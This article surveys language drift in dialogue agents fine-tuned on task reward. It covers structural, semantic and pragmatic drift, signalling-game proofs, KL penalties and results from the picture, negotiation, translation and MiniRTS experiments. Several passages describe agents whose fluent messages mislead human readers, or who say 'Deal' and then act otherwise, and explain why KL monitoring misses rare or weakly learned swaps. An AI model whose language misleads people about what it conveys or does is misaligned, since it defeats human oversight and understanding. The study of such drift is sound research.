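# Structural, semantic and functional language drift in dialogue agents fine-tuned on task reward

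## Three ways an agent's language can drift from human use

Language drift is a shift in a pretrained dialogue agent's language away from human use while the agent trains on a reward that does not score the language itself. Early work, from about 2017 to 2020, used small systems that translated captions, described pictures or bargained over a few objects. Researchers have since applied the term to large language models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) applies it to the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, which in some recent models has become hard for people to follow.

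Sullivan and Koller also define drift mathematically. For each prompt that a person might write, they compare the distribution of texts people would produce with the distribution the model produces, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Drift is the average divergence over prompts. Nobody can compute the human distribution, but Sullivan and Koller need it only as a fixed reference point for their proofs. Because the definition yields a single number, an agent that drops its articles could have the same amount of drift as one that writes flawless sentences with one noun swapped for another. The formula also doesn't include a listener, so it cannot detect when the agent's training partner and a human reader interpret a sentence differently. Judging whether people can still rely on what an agent writes requires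 a finer division, which the literature provides under names that vary somewhat between papers.

### The training set-up

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) describes a picture-description game for a speaker and a listener. Both see the same two pictures, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker sends one sentence, the listener picks a picture, and both receive 1 for the right pick and −1 for the wrong one. In an invented example, the target shows a woman in a red coat feeding ducks beside a pond. The other picture shows the same woman in the same coat standing next to a bench beside the same pond, with no ducks.

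Training begins with human text. The speaker's network assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the picture and the words so far, and each training step raises the probability of the word a person wrote. A speaker with this pretraining describes the duck picture in passable English. But the pretraining doesn't teach it to mention the ducks rather than the coat, because each caption in its training data describes one picture without regard to any other. Imitation has the same weakness in negotiation. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents on human negotiations over books, hats and balls, and found that agents that only imitated people wrote fluently but compromised too easily.

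The agent therefore goes through a second stage, in which it converses with a partner and learns from the result. Researchers usually use another model as the partner instead of a person. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) explains that learning from a score takes a great many conversations and that experiments with live partners are hard to reproduce. Training against another model, often a copy of the agent itself, is called self-play. At the end of each conversation, the agent receives a task reward, a score for the outcome alone. In the picture game the reward is the 1 or −1, and in the negotiation it is the value of the objects the agent ends up with, out of a possible 10.

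The training program then uses the score to update the speaker's network. Because the score arrives only once, at the end, it doesn't show which words contributed to it. Researchers usually handle this with a policy-gradient method, and the most common one in these experiments is REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. The speaker draws a message at random from its own probabilities, word by word. The training program compares the score with a baseline, roughly the agent's recent average. If the message did better than the baseline, the update makes every word in it more probable in that context, and if it did worse, the update makes them less probable. Over thousands of rounds, the messages that tend to precede good outcomes come to replace the others. Lewis and colleagues use a running average of past scores as the baseline and give words near the end of the dialogue somewhat more credit than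 early ones, but neither refinement involves judging the wording.

Drift also occurs without REINFORCE. Lu and colleagues used the Gumbel softmax straight-through estimator, which passes an approximate error signal from the listener back through the words into the speaker. They expected drift because this method also optimises only task completion, and they observed it.

Whether the listener also learns matters a good deal. A *joint partner* learns alongside the agent. In the experiment of Lazaridou and colleagues, the joint listener receives the right answer after each round and becomes more likely to pick that picture when it next meets the same message. Both agents can therefore change which picture a sentence is linked to. If the speaker happens to send an odd sentence for the duck picture, the listener learns to answer it correctly, the speaker earns a reward, and the sentence becomes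 more frequent. A *fixed partner* has frozen weights, so only the speaker can change. Lewis and colleagues froze theirs after they saw that updating both agents led the dialogue away from human language. Lazaridou and colleagues tried both arrangements; their fixed listener had first learned to respond to captions written by people. Even with a fixed partner, the agent learns what works on that particular model, which may or may not work on a person.

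A further precaution acts on the speaker directly. Before the second stage begins, the researchers keep a copy of the pretrained network, the reference model, and during training they charge the agent for moving its word probabilities away from those of the copy. In the form that is common today, the agent maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\,r(m)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)}\right]$$

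Here $m$ is a message, $r(m)$ is its task reward, $\pi_\theta(m)$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)$ are the probabilities that the agent and the reference model give it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models, so the term is called a KL penalty. Suppose the reference model would send a message one time in twenty and the agent now sends it four times in five. The ratio of the two probabilities is 16, and its natural logarithm is about 2.8. If winning the round gives a reward of 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.28 and a winning message still scores 0.72. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the penalty is about 1.39, which is larger than the reward for winning.

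Lazaridou and colleagues added a penalty of this kind because the reward updates were overwriting what the speaker had learned from captions. The penalty measures distance from the pretrained model, which is only a proxy for human language. It depends on how likely the pretrained speaker was to produce the message, regardless of what the listener does with it, so a sentence that the pretrained speaker already used often incurs little penalty.

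### Three messages that earn the same reward

Suppose the speaker and listener have trained together for a long time and now win nearly every round. Before the second stage, the speaker might have sent "The woman is feeding ducks" for the duck picture. Now its message could be different in at least three ways.

| Message for the duck picture | Kind of drift | Grammatical? | True of the target, in ordinary English? | Trained listener picks | A person picks |
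|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The woman is feeding ducks." | none | yes | yes | ducks | ducks |
| "woman duck duck feed feed" | structural | no | more or less | ducks | probably ducks |
| "The woman is standing next to a bench." | semantic | yes | no | ducks | bench |
| "The woman is wearing a red coat." | functional (pragmatic) | yes | yes, and of the other picture too | ducks | either, by guessing |

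The task reward is 1 in every row.

"Woman duck duck feed feed" is an example of *structural drift*, the loss of grammar and fluency. It looks like the worst of the three kinds of drift, but the content words have survived here, so a person would probably still find the right picture. With heavier damage, they no longer would. Lazaridou and colleagues measure structural drift by the probability that a text-only language model assigns to the message.

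The bench sentence is grammatical, but these two agents have come to use "bench" to mean ducks. This is *semantic drift*, in which words or whole sentences take on something other than their ordinary meaning. A person who trusts the sentence will confidently choose the wrong picture, but anyone who can see the target can catch the error, because there is no bench in it. Lazaridou and colleagues measure this drift by the probability of the message according to a captioning model that does see the target picture. The two measures overlap in practice, since gibberish is also an improbable caption.

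The red-coat sentence would pass both checks because it is good English and true of the target. But it is just as true of the other picture, so a person can only guess which one is meant. The trained listener picks the ducks every time because the two agents have settled on that sentence for that picture. This is *functional drift*, in which the language serves the task but misleads a human about what the agent is conveying or what it will do. More specifically, it is *pragmatic drift*, the form of functional drift in which the trained partner draws a different conclusion from a message than a human would. Lazaridou and colleagues found a case in their own results, the sentence "Mike has a hat" sent about two pictures in which Mike has a hat.

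The bench and coat cases can look alike, since the listener responds differently from a person in both. But reading "bench" as ducks contradicts the word's ordinary meaning, while the coat sentence keeps its ordinary meaning and carries extra information that only the partner has learned. Comparing the message with the picture therefore reveals the drift in the bench case but not in the coat case. Detecting pragmatic drift, as in the coat case, requires human listeners. Lazaridou and colleagues estimate it by subtracting the success rate with human listeners from the success rate with the joint listener. They call pragmatic drift perhaps the hardest kind to detect automatically, because it depends on the task and on how a person would interpret the message. This difference in success rates also appears when the messages are nonsense to people, so it isolates pragmatic drift only when the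 sentences are known to be grammatical and true.

### Where the names come from

Lewis and colleagues (2017) described "divergence from human language" without dividing it into kinds. Lee, Cho and Kiela first did so in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), where they trained two agents to translate French into German by way of English. They illustrate the division with a made-up message, "2 elephants and 1 lion". An agent under no constraint might send "floopy globber". Under a syntactic constraint, which rewards probable English, it might send "democracy is a political system", which is fluent but unrelated to the message. Only a semantic constraint, which ties the message to a picture, would produce something like "a pair of elephants and a large feline". "Syntactic" and "semantic" were therefore first labels for two remedies, and later became labels for the kinds of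 drift those remedies address. In the experiment, one agent showed semantic drift by writing "punk" for "child".

Lazaridou and colleagues adopted both types, renamed the first "structural", and added pragmatic drift, which they present as a new type. They use "functional" throughout their paper to describe a cause of drift rather than a type of drift. *Functional learning* is learning from the task reward, while *structural learning* is learning the patterns of language from text.

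Lu and colleagues, writing the same year, credit Lazaridou and colleagues with the division into structural, semantic and functional drift, and give an example of each. In structural drift, "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". In semantic drift, an agent uses "an old teaching" to mean "an old man". In functional drift, the language "results in unexpected actions", as when an agent agrees on a deal and then makes a different trade.

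In the second example, from Lee and colleagues, the agent's full sentence begins "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeats "table" several more times. Lee and colleagues discuss it as a message that leaves out the word "man", although the German-writing agent still produces "mann". Because the sentence has lost its grammar as well as its meaning, it is a poor example of semantic drift alone, and "punk" is a cleaner one.

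More seriously, Lu and colleagues attribute the deal example to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016), which contains no deals. Li and colleagues trained an open-ended chatbot on film and television subtitles, then had two copies talk to each other with nothing to trade. The reward had three parts: a turn should be hard to answer with something like "I have no idea", it should not repeat the speaker's previous turn, and it should cohere with the conversation so far. Half of the reward's weight is on the coherence term, which measures how probable the words are in context, so this is not task reward in the sense that matters for language drift.

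The closest match is in the negotiation paper of Lewis and colleagues, which Lu and colleagues cite for other points. One of that paper's agents would open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. This differs from the example because the contradiction is visible within a single message. The rules of the game also discourage the behaviour that Lu and colleagues describe. After the talking stops, each side separately enters the division it believes was agreed, and if the entries differ, both sides get nothing, so an agent that agreed to one split and entered another would normally score nothing. Lu and colleagues' example of an agent that agrees to one deal and executes another is therefore best read as an illustration of what could go wrong, not as an experimental result.

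Lu and colleagues measure structural drift by the probability a language model assigns to the English, and semantic drift by whether an image-retrieval system can find the right picture from the English. They have no measure of functional drift. Their October 2020 follow-up with Singhal, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, mentions only syntactic and semantic drift as examples.

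"Semantic drift" is the oldest of these terms. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, study pairs in which one agent writes instructions and another carries them out, and they define drift by what the second agent does. If "push red" mostly leads to the red button before training but does so less than half the time afterward, the phrase has drifted. In their strategy-game experiments, the instructing agent can only choose among the 500 most common instructions that people wrote, which rules out structural drift, so only meaning can change. *NeLLCom-Lex* (2025) measures semantic drift as the distance between the typical case a word stands for in the model and the typical case it stands for among people, and reports a jump after reinforcement learning in every condition. Both uses fit the definition given above, but historical linguists use the same term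 for the slow widening, narrowing or transfer of word meanings in human languages.

### Why pragmatic drift is only part of functional drift

"Pragmatic" and "functional" drift are defined as different failures, although each is third in its list and Lu and colleagues credit their list to Lazaridou and colleagues. Pragmatic drift occurs when the agent's partner understands a message differently from how a person would. The deal example concerns what the agent does next. When the agent writes "Deal", a human and the trained partner may both understand it as acceptance, and both may be wrong about the trade that follows. The measure that Lazaridou and colleagues propose, success with the partner minus success with people, could then be zero while people were being misled.

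This second failure could not have appeared in their picture game, because the speaker's only move is to send the sentence, and it takes no later action that the sentence could misrepresent. A negotiation allows both failures, since the agents talk first and decide afterwards. It is sensible to use "functional drift" for the whole family of failures, including the agent that writes one thing and does another, and "pragmatic drift" only for cases where the partner and a human read the same words differently. Neither term implies that the agent intends to mislead anyone, since the speaker with the red-coat sentence has simply received a reward for it many times.

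### Drift of other kinds

"Drift" has also become a common word for an agent losing track of its task or conversation. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses "behavioral drift" for the point in a series of actions when an agent begins to lose sight of its initial goal. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) is more likely to cause confusion because it uses the same term, "semantic drift", for meanings that become unstable over many turns of dialogue.

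These problems arise within one conversation and depend on the text that has accumulated since it began, while the network's weights stay the same. Language drift happens during training and is stored in the weights. One way to tell them apart is to restart with an empty conversation. An agent that had lost track of its goal now has it in context again, but a drifted speaker still sends "The woman is wearing a red coat" for the ducks in the first round.

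## Why task reward does not fix what words mean

A pair of agents that uses "bench" to mean ducks wins the picture game as often as a pair that speaks ordinary English. The reason is easiest to see in a smaller game from *Convention*, a 1969 book by the philosopher David Lewis (not the Lewis of the negotiation experiments). A sender sees which object is the target and sends a word. A receiver sees only the word and picks an object. Both win if the receiver picks the target and both lose otherwise, so neither gains by misleading the other.

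### Two codes with the same score

Suppose the target is a heron or an egret, with equal chances, and the sender can write "heron" or "egret". Let $s$ be the probability that the sender uses the word a person would use, and $r$ the probability that the receiver takes the word as a person would. The pair wins when both follow English, and also when both depart from it, because the two errors cancel. The success rate is therefore

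$$P = sr+(1-s)(1-r)$$

If $s$ and $r$ are both 1, the pair uses the human code and always wins. If both are 0, the pair uses the swapped code and also always wins, because the sender calls every heron an egret and the receiver takes "egret" to mean the heron. If one agent uses the human code and the other the swapped code, they always lose.

Exchanging $s$ for $1-s$ and $r$ for $1-r$ leaves the formula unchanged. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, state the general version for cooperative games: relabelling situations and actions in the same way for both partners does not change their expected reward, provided the relabelling preserves the rules and rewards. In the picture game, a message is an action whose wording does not itself affect the score, so the agents can swap words without changing their expected reward as long as both make the same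 swap. Sullivan and Koller have since proved a related result for language models rewarded only for their final answers.

The number of equivalent codes grows quickly. Ten objects and ten words allow 3,628,800 perfect codes, only one of which is English. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, simulated a speaker directing a listener to one of three landmarks with one of 20 symbols, which allows at least 6,840 incompatible codes. Pairs that trained together did well, but speakers could not communicate with listeners from other pairs. Hu and colleagues show the same failure without any language, in a game where two players each choose one of ten levers and score a point if they choose the same one. Agents that train together learn to score every time, but fail with a partner from a separate training run, which has settled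 on a different lever.

Theorists who study how signals evolve usually have no reason to prefer one code over another. The signals' meanings start out arbitrary, as *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) notes, and either of the two perfect codes is a solution. Selection for success also does not necessarily keep a language from changing once it works. Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013), in *Dynamics in atomic signaling games*, model a population whose members mostly imitate the most successful speakers. In their model, efficient languages prevail in the long run, but the language still drifts. For a dialogue agent, though, it matters a great deal which code it uses, because people already know one of them.

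### Where training ends up

The code a pair of agents reaches depends on the initial values of $s$ and $r$. Training follows the gradient of the success rate, which is $2r-1$ with respect to $s$ and $2s-1$ with respect to $r$. Each agent therefore moves towards English if its partner currently follows English more than half the time, and away from it if its partner does so less than half the time.

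Suppose the sender starts at $s=0.6$ and the receiver at $r=0.3$. The sender slightly favours the right word, while the receiver usually mistakes each bird's word for the other's. They win 46% of rounds, a little worse than guessing. At first $s$ falls because the receiver mostly misreads, and $r$ rises because the sender is mostly right. The sender changes faster because the gradient is −0.4 for $s$ and only 0.2 for $r$. By the time $s$ has dropped to 0.5, $r$ has climbed only to about 0.33. Both then fall, passing through $s=0.4$, $r=0.3$, where the pair wins 54% of rounds, and ending at 0 and 0, where it wins all of them. The success rate rises throughout, so a researcher watching only the reward would see nothing wrong.

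The outcome depends on whether $s+r$ starts above or below 1. The sum changes at the rate $2(s+r-1)$, so it falls faster and faster if it starts at 0.9 and rises if it starts at 1.1. If the sender had started at 0.8, the same receiver would have ended up following English.

With a human reader, $r$ stays at 1 and the success rate is $s$, so the gradient is 1 wherever the sender starts and every swapped word loses the round. A frozen model gives weaker protection because it preserves only the meanings it mostly gets right. If it reads a word correctly 80% of the time, the sender still does best with the human word, but if it does so only 30% of the time, the sender does best by always using the wrong one.

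### Rare and weakly learned words

A real vocabulary contains many such pairs of words, each with its own $s$ and $r$. "Duck" and "bench" appear in so many captions that both agents probably start near 1, far from the dividing line. "Heron" and "egret" are rarer, and an agent that has seen each only a few times may start close to one half, where the gradients are also small. With $r=0.55$, the sender's gradient is 0.1, a tenth of what it would be with a human reader. Policy-gradient training estimates this gradient from random rounds, and if herons seldom come up, a few lucky or unlucky rounds can move the pair across the line.

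Jacob and colleagues point to something similar in human languages, where words in frequent use are less likely to disappear.

A few examples of human usage can matter a lot for words that could either keep or lose their human meaning in training. Lerer and Peysakhovich study a convention's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning leads to that convention. They consider games in which an agent gains more from following a convention when its partner follows it more closely. In these games, correcting an agent's starting behaviour to match observed examples of the convention never shrinks the basin, and the right examples enlarge it. The proof covers agents that alternate best responses, not neural networks. But the researchers also ran a traffic simulation with neural-network drivers. Drivers that trained only with each other settled on the left side of the road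 in some runs and the right in others. Adding twenty observations of an existing group to a new driver's training, two for each of the group's ten drivers, was enough to bring the new driver onto the correct side.

The two-bird model is too simple to predict every case of semantic drift. It implies that a word keeps its meaning if both agents start out using it correctly more than half the time. Yet "child" became "punk" in the translation experiment, even though it is a common word. A neural network uses the same weights for many words, so an update that improves its use of one word can disturb another. Random sampling can also move agents off the path that the exact gradient would follow.

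### A second task with the opposite answers

Jacob and colleagues study the same game as the simplest case of their instruction-giving pairs, each made up of an *instructor* and an *executor*. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and the executor presses a button. Pressing red for a triangle or blue for a square earns the reward. The instructor's parameter $\theta_I$, which corresponds to $s$, is the probability of sending the command that names the right button. The executor's parameter $\theta_E$, which corresponds to $r$, is the probability of pressing the button that the command names. The gradients for $\theta_I$ and $\theta_E$ are $\theta_E-\tfrac12$ and $\theta_I-\tfrac12$. They are half the size of those above because the paper's reward formula has an extra factor of one half, which slows learning but doesn't change where it ends.

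Jacob and colleagues prove that an executor that starts above one half, on the human side, still drifts to 0 whenever $\theta_I+\theta_E$ starts below 1. At 0, it always presses blue when told to push red. For example, an executor that starts at 0.6 drifts to 0 if its instructor starts at 0.3. If the executor's starting value is equally likely to be anywhere from one half to 1, and the instructor's anywhere from 0 to 1, a quarter of the starting pairs drift, and in all of them the instructor starts below one half.

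Their remedy is to train the executor at the same time on a second task with the correct answers reversed, so a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. Each task has its own instructor, and the two instructors start with identical habits and send commands to the same executor. If both tend to send "push red" for a triangle, this is right for one task and wrong for the other, so their influences on the executor cancel exactly and $\theta_E$ doesn't move at first. But with $\theta_E$ at 0.6, "push red" leads to red more often than not, so one instructor learns to send it for triangles and the other learns to send it for squares. Once the instructors have separated, both tasks reward the executor for following the ordinary meaning, and $\theta_E$ climbs to 1. The result depends only on where $\theta_E$ starts, not on the instructors' initial habits, and any starting value above one half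 is enough.

The proof gives each agent a single adjustable number, which builds in the assumption that different commands lead to different actions. Jacob and colleagues call such policies the simplest possible. The executor's number must start on the human side of one half, the instructors must start out identical, and the two tasks must carry equal weight and have exactly opposite answers. The proof also assumes that learning follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps.

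The outcome depends on the instructors' starting habits. Suppose the executor's obedience still starts at 0.6. One instructor still starts with a 0.3 probability of sending "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square, but the other, whose task has the reversed answers, starts at 0.5. The executor's gradient is then −0.1 from the start, its obedience falls below one half before the instructors have corrected themselves, and all three agents end in the swapped code. In this model, a second task protects the executor if the instructors start close enough together, and they must start closer together as the executor's starting value approaches one half.

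### The strategy-game test

To test whether any of this carries over to neural networks, Jacob and colleagues used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. Each type of unit is strong against some types and weak against others. Cavalry, for instance, do extra damage to swordsmen. The instructor chooses a command such as "attack with dragon", and the executor controls the individual units. Both first learned by imitation from 5,392 games played by pairs of people, with 76,045 commands and the actions that followed them. They then trained jointly by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw.

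For multitask training, Jacob and colleagues created more versions of the game by changing the units' strengths. Each version had its own instructor, and all shared one executor. The versions were not the exact opposites that the proof requires, but they called for different armies and so different commands.

One test paired the trained executors with an instructor that had only learned to imitate people and had never adapted to the executors. An executor that had kept the ordinary meanings of words should perform better with this instructor. The table shows win rates under the original rules against opponents that follow fixed scripts.

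| Executor's training | Total games | With its own instructor | With the imitation-only instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 15,000 | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| One version | 45,000 | 86.9% | 59.2% |
| Three versions | 45,000 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
| Three versions | 135,000 | 90.6% | 67.2% |

When Jacob and colleagues compare executors with equal numbers of games per version, multitask training leads with the new instructor by 60.7% to 48.4%, but the multitask executor has played three times as many games in total. With 45,000 games each, the lead shrinks to 1.5 points. In three other tests, with instructors from further versions of the game, it is between 2.4 and 4.2 points when total games are equal. The single-version pair does much better with its own instructor at 45,000 games, but most of that extra skill disappears when the instructor changes. Some of it may have been a private code,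 but some was surely better strategy, since its instructor had practised three times as long on the original rules, and the imitation-only instructor is a weak strategist whatever the executor understands.

A more direct test is to compare the unit a command names with the unit the executor builds. Jacob and colleagues sampled commands, gave them to each executor, and kept the cases in which the command told it to build, create, train or make a named unit and it trained a unit of any type. For each unit named, they calculated how often the executor built each type, and they put the results in a grid with a column for each unit named and a row for each unit built. The diagonal holds the cases in which the executor built the unit named, and the other cells hold the mismatches.

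The off-diagonal entries add up to 2.98 after joint training on one version and 1.98 after multitask training, a reduction of about a third. The totals can exceed 1 because they sum probabilities over several columns. If the grid has six columns, for the peasant and the five fighting units, the average chance of a mismatch falls from about 50% to about 33%, so multitask training did not give the complete protection shown in the proof. Some of the remaining mismatches may not be drift. Jacob and colleagues give no total for the executor before reinforcement learning, and an executor told to train a dragon would also be counted as mismatched if it first trained a peasant to gather the resources.

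Some words shifted more than others. "Swordman" shifted towards spearman, and Jacob and colleagues suggest this is because the spearman is slightly stronger overall, so an executor that misreads the command does unexpectedly well. The mechanism differs from that in the signalling game, where the swapped code earns only as much reward as the human code and the starting point determines which one the agents learn. In MiniRTS, misreading a command can earn more than following it, so task reward can favour changing the meaning of even a word that both agents know well.

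### What a KL penalty charges for

Task reward leaves the human and swapped codes tied, but the KL penalty breaks the tie under favourable conditions. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows this by splitting the penalty into two parts, one for shifting between groups of responses and one for rewording within a group. Rewording that leaves the reward unchanged only increases the penalty, so an agent that is free to find the best trade-off between reward and penalty goes back to the reference model's wording. If the receiver understood both codes equally well, the sender would therefore go back to English.

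A receiver that has already adapted to the swapped code changes the calculation, because the swapped word now earns more. Write $R(m)$ for the task reward of message $m$, since $r$ is in use. The best trade-off between reward and penalty, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves step by step, is

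$$\pi^*(m)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(m)}{\beta}\right)$$

The agent starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. A message that was 100,000 times less likely than another can become the more likely of the two if its reward is sufficiently higher.

An example with invented probabilities shows how much the penalty differs between changes. It uses the natural logarithm, so the unit is the nat, and assumes that the agent now makes each change at every opportunity.

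| Change in the sender's language | Reference probability | Cost per use | How often | Average cost per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps a well-learned word | 0.00001 | 11.5 nats | 1 message in 100 | 0.115 nats |
| Swaps a weakly learned word | 0.4 | 0.9 nats | 1 message in 100 | 0.009 nats |
| Always sends the same one of five equally likely true captions | 0.2 | 1.6 nats | every message | 1.6 nats |
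| Sends five ungrammatical words | 0.001 for each word | 34.5 nats | every message | 34.5 nats |

Ungrammatical text incurs such a large penalty because the penalty adds up over the whole text. Language-model training usually applies it at every token (a word or a piece of one), as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes in an overview of the field, so the total grows as long as an agent continues to write broken English. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an extreme real example from a search for strings of tokens that would score highly with an automatic judge of answers. The best string found was 133 tokens long and had a penalty of about 1,340 nats under the chat model Llama 2, or roughly 10 nats per token. A model that produced it only once in 100 answers would still average 13.35 nats per answer, more than a hundred times the average for the well-learned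 swap in the table.

A rare swap adds only 0.115 nats to the overall KL divergence, so someone who monitors only that figure would hardly notice the change. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the overall figure near a target. The low average doesn't make the swap more worthwhile for the agent, because the extra reward also comes only once in 100 messages. In the message where the swap happens, the penalty is still based on the full 11.5 nats.

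Weakly learned words are a worse problem. If the reference model calls a heron an egret 40% of the time, an agent that always does so incurs a penalty of only 0.9 nats. The penalty is therefore weakest for the words that are most likely to swap according to the signalling game. It also applies only to the text that the agent writes. If the executor learns to press blue when told "push red", the instructor's wording hasn't changed, so a penalty on that wording does not increase.

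The caption habit incurs only a small penalty because the reference model already writes each of the five captions one time in five. Always sending "The woman is wearing a red coat" as a private code incurs a penalty of 1.6 nats, the same as always sending "The woman is feeding ducks", which a person could use.

Raising $\beta$ does not close the gap between these cases. If the receiver has fully adapted to a swap of the well-learned word, the human word earns −1 and the swapped word earns 1, and a $\beta$ of about 0.174 holds the sender to even odds between them. If a receiver instead picks the ducks whenever it gets the coat sentence and guesses after the other four captions, those four earn an average reward of 0. At the same $\beta$, the sender still sends the coat sentence about 99% of the time. To bring that down to even odds, $\beta$ would have to rise to about 0.72. The reward for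 a single winning message might then be too small to move the sender far from the captions, even where doing so would help people.

Long conversations may weaken the penalty further. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) analyses a reference model that is an ideal Bayesian predictor of trusted behaviour, which gives some probability to every rule that could explain what it has seen. These include rules under which behaviour changes after an unprecedented event. If an agent adopts a simple new rule after such an event, its total penalty is limited by the complexity of the rule and the event, however long it follows the rule. This suggests that a consistent swap in language could incur a large penalty at first and a small one later, as the conversation so far leads the reference model to give the swap a higher probability. The effect would not help a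 speaker that starts afresh after each sentence. The theorem concerns an idealised predictor, so experiments are needed to show how far the effect extends to real models.

A KL penalty therefore strongly resists structural drift, because the reference model assigns low probability to one word after another. It also limits semantic drift for words that the reference model has learned well, but it does little for poorly learned words and does not stop a partner from changing how it interprets words. It has little effect on pragmatic drift, because the pretrained agent might have written every one of the sentences. If an agent writes "Deal" as often as people do but then makes a different trade, the penalty is zero because its wording hasn't changed.

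## The translation game: lost grammar and changed word meanings

In a signalling game with two words, a researcher can work out what each word has come to mean. Drift in whole sentences is harder to measure, because there are many acceptable ways to word a message, and when an agent writes an odd one it is often unclear what it should have written. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by turning translation into a game between two agents. Every message has a known meaning and a human version to compare it with, so they could measure how far the agents' English drifted while their task score improved.

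### The design

The first agent translates a French picture caption into English. The second agent sees only the English and translates it into German. The reward depends only on the German, so the agents can use the English to pass information in any form that improves the German translation.

The captions come from Multi30k, a collection of about 30,000 pictures, each with the same caption in French, English and German. The agents receive the French caption as input, and the German caption is the target. They never train on the English captions, which Lee and colleagues kept for checking the agents' messages. Games built on navigation or open dialogue usually have no such reference captions, so if a negotiating agent writes a strange sentence, researchers can't compare it with the one it should have sent.

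Lee and colleagues compared the agents' text with the human captions using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a machine translation and a human one. BLEU is based on how many of the machine's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also appear in the human version, and it penalizes translations that are too short. German BLEU measures how well the pair does its task, while English BLEU measures how close the messages are to what a person wrote. Lee and colleagues measured drift by the fall in English BLEU during training.

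Both agents first trained on IWSLT, a collection of translated TED talks, one learning to translate French to English and the other English to German. They had seen no Multi30k captions when the game began, and captions use different words from talks, so they had plenty to learn that was unrelated to inventing a code.

### The rewards

Write $e$ for the English message, $g$ for the human German caption and $v$ for the picture. In the basic version of the game, the English-writing agent receives

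$$R_{\text{task}}=\log p_B(g\mid e)$$

where $p_B$ is the probability that the German-writing agent gives to the human German caption after reading the message. The logarithm is negative and rises towards zero as the German caption becomes more probable. The English-writing agent learns from this reward by REINFORCE, with a small bonus for keeping its word choices varied.

The German-writing agent is a joint partner. It learns by ordinary supervised training to produce the human German caption from whatever English it receives.

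The next version adds a reward for probable English:

$$R_{\text{LM}}=\log p_B(g\mid e)+\beta_{\text{LM}}\log p_{\text{LM}}(e)$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the probability of the message under a separate language model trained on ordinary English text, and $\beta_{\text{LM}}$ weights the new term. Lee and colleagues tried four such language models: one trained on WikiText103, a set of Wikipedia articles, one on each of the picture-caption collections MS COCO and Flickr30k, and one on all three. Giving this reward after every word instead of once per sentence produced worse results. They suspect that the agent then optimized the frequent language reward and neglected the task.

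This term is weaker than the KL penalty against a copy of the pretrained agent. That copy receives the agent's input, so it can assign a low probability to "punk" as a translation of "enfant" (child). The language model here cannot, because it never receives the French text. Lu and colleagues also point out that a reward of this form is only half of a KL penalty. The other half rewards the agent for keeping its output varied. The translation game does this with a separate bonus, but that bonus has its own weight.

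Grounding, which ties a message to something outside the text, supplies the missing check on content. The full reward is

$$R_{\text{LM+G}}=\log p_B(g\mid e)+\beta_{\text{LM}}\log p_{\text{LM}}(e)+\beta_G\log p_G(v\mid e)$$

The last term comes from a retrieval model trained on Flickr30k to match captions with pictures, and it is higher when the model matches the message to the right picture. Lee and colleagues also tested the picture term without the language-model term. The pictures affect only the reward, and the agents work only from text.

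Lee and colleagues also capped each message at the length of its French source. The English-writing agent gains nothing by ending a message, and in early runs it tended to repeat the same word. BLEU falls quickly as messages grow, because every surplus word counts as an error, so the drop caused by very long messages would have hidden the effect of any other change in the English.

They trained each joint version with three different random seeds and averaged the results. They chose when to stop training by German BLEU on held-out captions, so the English scores describe the agents at the point where someone who cared only about the task would have stopped.

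### The results

The table gives average BLEU on the Multi30k test captions, with the standard deviation over the three runs in brackets.

| Training on captions | Text behind the language model | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German-writing agent only; the other frozen | – | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Task reward | – | 12.38 (0.67) | 24.51 (1.48) |
| Task and pictures | – | 14.20 (1.58) | 26.23 (1.08) |
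| Task and language model | WikiText103 | 21.63 (1.25) | 26.88 (0.12) |
| Task and language model | MS COCO | 25.05 (1.40) | 27.66 (0.34) |
| Task and language model | Flickr30k | 24.85 (1.14) | 27.60 (0.27) |
| Task and language model | All three | 23.60 (1.05) | 27.67 (0.39) |
| Task, language model and pictures | WikiText103 | 23.65 (1.91) | 27.87 (0.15) |
| Task, language model and pictures | MS COCO | 26.24 (0.28) | 27.86 (0.24) |
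| Task, language model and pictures | Flickr30k | 25.99 (1.62) | 27.82 (0.41) |
| Task, language model and pictures | All three | 24.75 (0.40) | 28.08 (0.73) |

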